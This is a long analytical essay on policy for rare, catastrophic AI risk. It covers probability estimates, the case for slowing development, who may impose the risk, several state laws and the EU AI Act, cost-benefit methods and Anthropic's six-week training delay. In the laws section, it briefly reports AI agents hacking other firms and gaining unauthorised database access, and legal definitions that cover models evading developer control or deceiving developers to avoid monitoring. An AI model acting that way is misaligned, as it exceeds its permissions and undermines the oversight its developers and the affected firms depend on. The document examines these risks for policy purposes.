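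Price's rule shows which dangers deserve attention, but not how much to spend on them. Price compares the uneven burden of proof to a criminal trial, where the prosecution has to prove more because convicting an innocent person is so bad. That comparison favours precaution only if wrongly ignoring the danger is worse than wrongly acting on it.

He also argues that governments should address immediate and long-term risks together, since early decisions about a technology constrain later ones. The case for doing so is strongest if catastrophe would come from converging harms. If Bales is right about how such harms interact, reducing present ones would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If the danger is instead a sudden loss of control over one system, the research needed to prevent it overlaps less with work on present harms, and the two compete more directly for money.

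Some critics add that the AI industry benefits from talk of extinction. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, argues that apocalyptic ideas feed hype and help the industry attract investment. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed. A company's interest in a claim is a good reason to check the claim independently, but does not make it false. Companies can also profit from denying a danger, as Price's example of managers overruling engineers suggests.

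### An estimate above 10 per cent

The dispute reached a much wider public in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, TheWrap reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science work at the company, backed the claim with an estimate. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote, according to *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026).

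Hubinger's figure is far above the AI experts' median in the 2022 tournament, even though theirs covered the years to 2050. It is one person's judgement, so every objection that Narayanan and Kapoor raise applies to it. News reports also differed on what the figure meant. Scribner's quotation includes no condition, but Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that Hubinger considered current risks low and was describing a future without proper safeguards.

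The probability of catastrophe without safeguards can be much higher than the overall probability. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent without proper safeguards and 1 per cent with them, and there is a 70 per cent chance that developers will adopt them. The overall risk is 3.7 per cent, but that figure is of little use to someone deciding whether to require safeguards, who needs to compare the risks with and without them. Citing a forecaster's low overall estimate as a reason not to regulate is also misleading if the estimate is low because the forecaster expects regulation.

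A second reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a similar point about asteroids. If people were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of a catastrophic impact would be close to zero, but only because they would act. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applies the same reasoning to AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. His company benefits from the view that careful developers can make AI safe, but the point still holds, and it means the likelihood of catastrophe has no single value until someone specifies a policy.

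### When slowing down has its own dangers

The weekend after Hubinger's post, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling on the industry to increase AI capabilities more slowly. He argues that measures to prevent harm need time to catch up, and says progress would still seem fast. He also describes the downsides of not building AI at all. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that authoritarian governments may end up controlling it if careful developers abstain.

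Delaying advanced AI might reduce the risk of extinction, but it would also delay cures. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a third of those deaths, a one-year delay would result in 20 million more deaths, or 0.25 per cent of the world's population. By this rough calculation, counting only people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. People who also value future generations would accept a smaller reduction. So would people who count years of life lost instead of deaths, because most people who die of disease are old and have fewer years left to lose.

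The threshold is lower if AI would prevent fewer deaths, or if a slowdown could exempt medical uses. But a delay that doesn't improve safety only does harm, so someone has to estimate how much a year's delay would improve safety, which is much harder than counting deaths from disease.

Weighing the danger from rivals comes closer to comparing one tail risk with another, because a permanent worldwide dictatorship could also count as an existential catastrophe. The following probabilities are illustrative and assume that only one of the two catastrophes can happen.

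| | Keep racing | Slow down |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | 5% | 3% |
| A permanent worldwide dictatorship | 1% | 2% |
| Either catastrophe | 6% | 5% |

Slowing down is better if the two outcomes are equally bad, but racing is better if dictatorship is more than twice as bad as extinction. The ranking also depends on how reliable the figures are. If the risk of extinction were ten times lower in both columns, slowing down would prevent only 0.2 percentage points of it while adding one point to the risk of dictatorship. Racing would then be better unless extinction were more than five times as bad as dictatorship.

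Fat tails are a reason to take rare extremes seriously whether AI development is slowed or not, so they cannot show which policy is better. If both expected losses were infinite, the difference between them would be undefined. Maximin, which picks the policy with the least bad worst case, doesn't help either when each policy could end in catastrophe, unless people agree on which catastrophe is worse. Choosing between the policies requires finite values for both outcomes and an estimate of how much the choice changes the probability of each. People who say that uncertainty about extinction rules out slowing down face the same difficulty, because the chance that slowing down would produce a lasting dictatorship is no easier to estimate from past cases.

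The effect of slowing down depends largely on who does it. Scribner describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone gains if all companies slow down but a company that pauses alone falls behind. The same would apply between countries if the United States slowed down and China did not. An agreement would avoid most of the added risk from rivals, whereas a pause by one cautious company might barely reduce the risk from AI. But the situation is a prisoner's dilemma only if all the competitors prefer a joint slowdown to a race. A company or government that thinks the danger is negligible would rather everyone raced than slowed down together.

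### Who may take the risk

People who agree on the probability of catastrophe could still disagree about who has the right to accept the risk. A 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, nearly all among people who have no say in what AI companies do. According to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026), the departing Anthropic researcher accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks why society gives private companies such power over humanity's future.

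People routinely impose small risks on strangers, for example by driving. If everyone could veto any risk to themselves, nobody could drive. Societies accept driving partly because most people benefit from it, the rules apply to all drivers, and insurance compensates victims. Extinction would leave no one to compensate, and a few companies would receive a large share of the profits from taking the risk. Imposing a risk of extinction therefore requires stronger public consent than driving does, though the acceptable risk isn't necessarily zero.

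Supporters of a ban also have to justify it, because it would harm people who never agreed to it, including patients who might otherwise have lived to see a cure. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants the state to restrict freedom. Their opponents could reply that a developer who endangers other people is already restricting what those people can do with their lives, so both sides must justify their position.

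Leaving the decision to each developer also raises the chance that someone builds a dangerous system. Suppose ten companies each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that such a system is safe to build. If their errors are independent, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them goes ahead. The most optimistic company then decides for everyone, even if all ten are equally careful and well-meaning. Shared information or outside review could prevent this, but a single reviewer could make the same mistake for the whole industry.

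Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises the question of authority about Amodei's proposal to slow the AI race. He agrees that competition for profit makes serious harm more likely, but he questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Tom Wheeler (2026) of the Brookings Institution, a Washington policy research organisation, similarly objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the Trump administration's AI accord lets companies define the scope of their own oversight.

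A national law would give the decision more legitimacy within one country, although people elsewhere would still bear the risk without a vote. An international agreement would represent more of the people at risk, but it would take longer to reach and would include governments that do not represent their own citizens well.

### The response to Amodei

Karpf notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, both responded favourably to Amodei's essay. In *AIpocalypse Now*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) took this sudden agreement as a bad sign. He argues that rational decision-making usually stops once everyone begins talking about an issue, and he calls the new enthusiasm for "pacing" nonrational. Yet he expects AI to cause the next attack on the scale of 11 September, the next financial crisis and the next pandemic, and perhaps a world war.

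Ferguson therefore shares much of Amodei's alarm and objects mainly to how people are responding. Sudden agreement is weak evidence of a mistake, though, because convincing new evidence could also lead people to agree quickly. His list of disasters gives a better sense of how many things could go wrong than of how likely they are.

Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, is sceptical of both industry self-regulation and new laws that cover all AI. He argues that "there is no 'one' AI", only tools with particular uses in defence, commerce, communications and medicine, and that existing laws, with some changes, can therefore deal with the dangers. In support, he cites Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, and a 19 September post in which Donald Trump said the existing criminal and civil justice system could deal with anything bad.

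Khan's words support only part of this. She wrote that companies are not exempt from existing law, but also that governments "can and must pursue any new efforts" while enforcing it. Uses do differ between sectors, but many products run on the same few models, so regulators who each watch one sector might miss a shared flaw. Liability also deters a company only if the company and the courts survive the disaster and the company can afford to pay for the damage.

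Brookings scholars have tried to give weight to both immediate and long-term risks. In 2025, *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recommended spending most time and energy on more urgent risks, but insisted that policymakers understand existential risk. In September 2026, a Brookings podcast, *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?*, discussed whether existential fears were overshadowing immediate threats.

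In his post of 19 September, which Lind quotes, Trump put the industry's growth first. He promised to "cherish it, help it, and watch over it" without hindering it, while looking out for anything bad. The accord that Wheeler criticises lets the companies decide the extent of that oversight.

### Facts and values

Most of these disputes are partly factual and partly moral. If both sides accepted the same evidence, only the moral disagreement would remain.

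| Subject | Questions of fact | Questions of value |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | Do past cases or forecasting records predict anything about AI catastrophe? | How much evidence does a government need before it restricts people? |
| Attention | Do warnings of extinction take time and money from present harms? | How should help for people harmed now compare with protection from an unlikely disaster? |
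| Slowing down | How much would it reduce the risk, delay cures or help rivals? | How bad is permanent dictatorship compared with extinction, and how much do future generations count? |
| Authority | Do companies keep their safety promises, and does existing law cover the danger? | Who may accept a risk on behalf of everyone, and who may forbid it? |

Because the two parts are mixed, it is seldom possible to tell from a probability alone what policy someone supports. Khan once called herself a technology optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor report that this bewildered experts, and add that they would reserve the word "optimist" for a figure about a thousand times lower.

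Narayanan and Kapoor's dispute with Amodei is more factual than their appeal to liberal principles suggests. A forecasting site had given a 96 per cent chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that if they agreed with this forecast, they would support making the safe transition to such systems a global priority. They disagreed because the site's definition relied on exam results in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they consider a poor guide to what AI can do in the world. By their reasoning, evidence of AI systems doing long, open-ended work without help would weaken their position, but higher exam scores would not.

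## Laws, insurance and company rules aimed at rare AI disasters

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws on catastrophic AI risk without settling how likely a catastrophe is. The laws describe a kind or size of harm and leave developers to judge whether their own models could cause it.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that an advanced model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

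- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commit a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human supervision
- evade the control of its developer or user

The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Each company decides what level of capability would make a model dangerous.

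New York adopted the same definition in the final version of its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in March 2026. Illinois followed in July with a nearly identical definition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois is the only one of the three states to require yearly outside audits.

| | Harm that counts | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
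|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Over 50 people or $1 billion, single incident | 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York | Same | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Nearly the same | 72 hours | Same as New York | Starts 1 January 2027, with safety plans and audits from 2028 |
| European Union | No figure | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2026 |

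All three state laws could be short-lived. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that US Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

The 50-death threshold has no special basis. An earlier version of California's bill set the threshold at 100 deaths, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, and so did New York's original act. If deaths per incident had a tail exponent of 0.7, halving the threshold would cover about 1.6 times as many incidents.

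Both numbers are tiny compared with the tenth of humanity in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of catastrophe. The median expert on the institute's panel thought it more likely than not that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths, or very costly damage, by 2050. The state laws therefore apply to events that many experts expect as well as to very unlikely ones, and their definition does not distinguish between an incident that kills 51 people and one that kills 51 million.

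### What a single incident leaves out

If unsupervised AI agents cheated 20,000 people out of $100,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but each theft would fall far below SB 53's threshold. A court might treat the whole campaign as one incident, since SB 53 does not define "incident". Without such a ruling, harm that accumulates across separate thefts falls outside the law's definition, however large the total.

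The definition handles the other forms of convergence unevenly:

- **Required steps:** These are mostly covered. The model only has to contribute materially, so the risk still counts if an attack also needs a careless employee and an unpatched server.
- **Alternative routes:** Only the three listed kinds of conduct count. Mass unemployment and the concentration of power, which are both on Bales's list of harms, do not.
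- **Shared causes:** A defect that made thousands of customers' systems fail on the same day might be a single incident, but it would count only if the model had also done one of the three listed things.
- **Cascades:** If a cyberattack cuts off a hospital's power, the resulting deaths probably count. A financial cascade is harder to include, because New York excludes losses in the value of shares.

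New York also lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. That is fair to a company whose model played a minor part, but if five companies' models contribute to a disaster, each company can blame the other four.

SB 53's reporting rules leave a related gap. They count a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. They also count a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into another company's database without hurting anyone may therefore go unreported. Leaving such small failures out of the record makes failures look more likely to spread than they are.

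Singer, Bateman and colleagues note in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that models have already gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They want California to receive enough information about serious incidents, and they defend SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later laws. For that purpose, the reporting threshold matters more than the definition of catastrophe.

### The European definition

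The EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that build on a model. The definition does not depend on a number of deaths.

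This wording can include accumulated harm, a flaw that many products share, and a cascade from one product to the next. It is also much vaguer than a count of 50 casualties, because people can argue for years about whether an effect on society is significant.

The Act avoids some of that argument by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model, and says that autonomy and the use of tools can be decisive. These tests measure the model itself, but the danger from a convergence may depend more on how many hospitals or banks rely on the model.

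The duties also fall on each company separately. People drafting the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice assumed the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. A company can test its own model thoroughly and still miss what happens when that model interacts with a competitor's.

Enforcement is only beginning. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

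By October the Commission's AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked other firms. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches, with some arguing that its research exemption applies to tests of unreleased models. If they are right, the Act would not cover accidents during development, whereas SB 53 explicitly covers development and internal use.

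### Counting catastrophe in official cost-benefit analysis

American agencies face another obstacle when they write their own rules. They use a White House document, Circular A-4, to compare a rule's costs with its benefits, but the benefit of preventing a rare disaster depends largely on a probability that nobody can measure. Suppose a safety rule costs 2 billion dollars a year and would prevent one in ten disasters that each cost 5 trillion dollars. The rule pays for itself if the yearly chance of such a disaster is above 0.4 per cent. At 0.04 per cent the benefit is a tenth of the cost, and at 4 per cent it is ten times the cost.

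Agencies have often left potential disasters out of their analyses. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Alasdair Phillips-Robins (2022) found no public federal assessment that put a value on regulating misaligned AI, reducing the harm from pandemics or preventing bioterrorism. Phillips-Robins adds that the Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero.

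The article, published by the Institute for Law and AI, proposes amending the circular. Agencies would still have to quantify catastrophic risks and would have to consider fat tails. When the result depends on a very uncertain estimate of a very small probability, they would also have to justify the decision in words. The amendment is meant to keep agencies from ignoring extreme risks, but not to demand precision that no one can supply. Phillips-Robins also wants the president to require agencies to report yearly on the catastrophic risks in their fields.

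Some economists think such numbers are worthless. John Kay and Mervyn King write that people can discuss catastrophic pandemics or "our subjection to robots" only through stories. Phillips-Robins replies that officials have to choose anyway, and that their choices imply probabilities. In the example above, an official who rejects the rule because of its cost acts as if the chance were below 0.4 per cent.

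The reply is sound but limited. It shows whether the decision assumes a chance above or below 0.4 per cent, not that the official has a precise estimate. But this decision requires only a judgement about which side of that break-even figure the chance falls on, which is easier to make than a precise estimate.

Agencies usually assess one rule at a time, which causes a problem when trends converge, and the amendment would not solve it. If a disaster requires both a stolen model and an unguarded laboratory, a rule that secured either would prevent it, and two agencies could each claim the full benefit. If attackers can instead switch between two routes, closing only one achieves little, so each rule would fail the test alone even though the two together might pass easily.

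The Biden administration revised the circular in 2023, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 version.

### Dark speculation

Break-even figures are useful only for disasters that someone has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that no one has imagined. They propose trying to imagine as many of the last group as possible, to avoid what Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record.

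Their procedure runs in rounds:

1. An agency, which could be a public body, an insurer or a charity, writes a detailed story of one disaster. It sets out who does what, in what order, and which different choices would have prevented the harm.
2. Underwriters, who price risks for insurers, estimate the probability of the story over a given period and the loss if it comes true.
3. The underwriters also revise their estimates as real events occur.
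4. The agency combines the estimates, publishes them with the story, and starts on the next one.

The writers and the underwriters work independently of each other, which matters because someone who has spent weeks making a disaster believable is badly placed to judge how likely it is.

To combine the results, Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance model, the compound Poisson process:

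X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

X(t) is the total loss up to time t, N(t) is the number of disasters by then, and each Z is the loss from one disaster. In the simplest version, disasters occur at random at a constant average rate, λ, and the loss from each does not depend on how many occur. The expected total loss by time t is then λ × t × the average loss per disaster.

Suppose underwriters have priced three stories. The figures are invented.

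| Story | Average rate | Loss (billion dollars) | Expected loss per year (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents attack a payment network | Once in 20 years | 4 | 200 |
| A terrorist makes a nerve agent with AI's help | Once in 200 years | 20 | 100 |
| AI-assisted sabotage of a national power grid | Once in 500 years | 200 | 400 |
| All three | Once in 18 years | 12 on average | 700 |

The expected loss over ten years is 7 billion dollars, but there is a 57 per cent chance that nothing happens and a 2 per cent chance of losing at least 200 billion.

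Suppose the writers think of a fourth disaster, which would cost a trillion dollars and is expected once in 1,000 years. It adds a billion dollars to the yearly expected loss, more than the first three together. The best argument for the method is that leaving out one unimagined event can matter more than every error in pricing the others. But the total also grows with each story the writers add, which is a weakness. Carpenter and colleagues note that the events can be added up only if they do not overlap.

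Adding detail to a scenario makes its losses easier to estimate, but it also makes the scenario less probable, because each detail is another thing that has to happen. For example, an attack on a particular street corner on a particular Tuesday has practically no chance of occurring. Officials want to know the chance of any attack of that general kind, so underwriters have to decide which details to ignore.

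### The terrorism exercise

The procedure copies one that American insurers already follow under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires them to estimate their losses from imaginary attacks. The 2024 exercise described a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta at 11 in the morning on 19 September 2023, a kind of attack that had never happened in any city. It gave the street corner, the wind direction and the neighbourhoods at the edge of the contamination. Insurers had to estimate property damage, lost business and the medical costs of workers in the area.

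Carpenter proposed in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (August 2026) that the federal government run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

However, the precedent supports only half of the method. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers mainly had to estimate their losses, which they can work out from a list of the buildings and employers they cover, and did not have to estimate how likely the bomb was. For AI, the probability is harder to estimate than the losses, and insurers have few past losses to guide them.

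An exercise limited to losses could still be useful. If every insurer had to estimate its losses from the same failure at one major AI provider, the government could see how many would face large claims on the same day. That would reveal a shared cause of losses before it did any damage, and nobody would need to know how likely the failure was.

### What underwriters cannot price

The model in *Dark Speculation* assumes that losses have a finite average and a moment-generating function, a formula used to derive the average, the variance and so on. Power-law losses have no such function, and those with the fattest tails, which may include cyber losses, have no finite average either. Capping the losses would make the calculation possible, but the answer would depend heavily on the cap, as it did for epidemics.

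The simple version also treats disasters as independent. Suppose the grid attack has a one in four chance of setting off a financial crisis that costs 400 billion dollars, which adds 200 million dollars a year to the expected loss. The underwriters will include this loss if the writers put the crisis in the story, but they may miss the link if they price the attack and the crisis separately. The method therefore handles a cascade within one story better than one that spans several stories.

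Other losses have no useful price. Extinction would leave nobody to file a claim, and a permanent dictatorship might do little damage to insured property. Carpenter and colleagues say that making such risks insurable is not their main purpose, and an agency could ask underwriters to estimate deaths or lost freedoms instead of dollars. But underwriters have no special skill in making such estimates.

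### Six weeks at Anthropic

A company can also act on tail risk on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continues. The company is also holding back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

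In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the training delay and gave a median estimate that dangerous capabilities would arrive 2 to 3 days later. At METR's earlier figure of one doubling every four months, the length of task AI can complete grows by about 1.5 per cent in that time.

By a rough estimate based on deaths from disease, delaying advanced AI by one year would result in 20 million deaths. A delay of two and a half days would result in the deaths of about 140,000 people, or 0.0017 per cent of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the postponement would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by only about 1 in 60,000. If it delayed cures by the full six weeks, it would have to lower the risk by about 1 in 3,500.

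Whether it achieves either depends on what Anthropic does with the time. The estimate of 2 to 3 days measures how much longer the world has to prepare, but not the value of six weeks' work on security. That value could be large if the work stopped someone from stealing the next model, or nothing if the work failed. Nobody outside the company can check this yet.

A pause by one company has limited effect because any other developer may be able to cause a disaster on its own. Suppose that five developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing one in a given year, and that a developer poses no danger while it pauses. If one of them pauses for six weeks, the chance of at least one disaster that year falls from 4.90 to 4.79 per cent. If all five do, it falls to 4.35 per cent.

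Phillips-Robins argues that markets provide too little prevention because whoever pays to prevent a catastrophe captures only part of the benefit. Anthropic bears most of the commercial cost of its delay, while nearly everyone who might be safer because of it is outside the company. A rule that applied to all developers would spread the cost and lead to more prevention, but none of the three state laws requires a pause.
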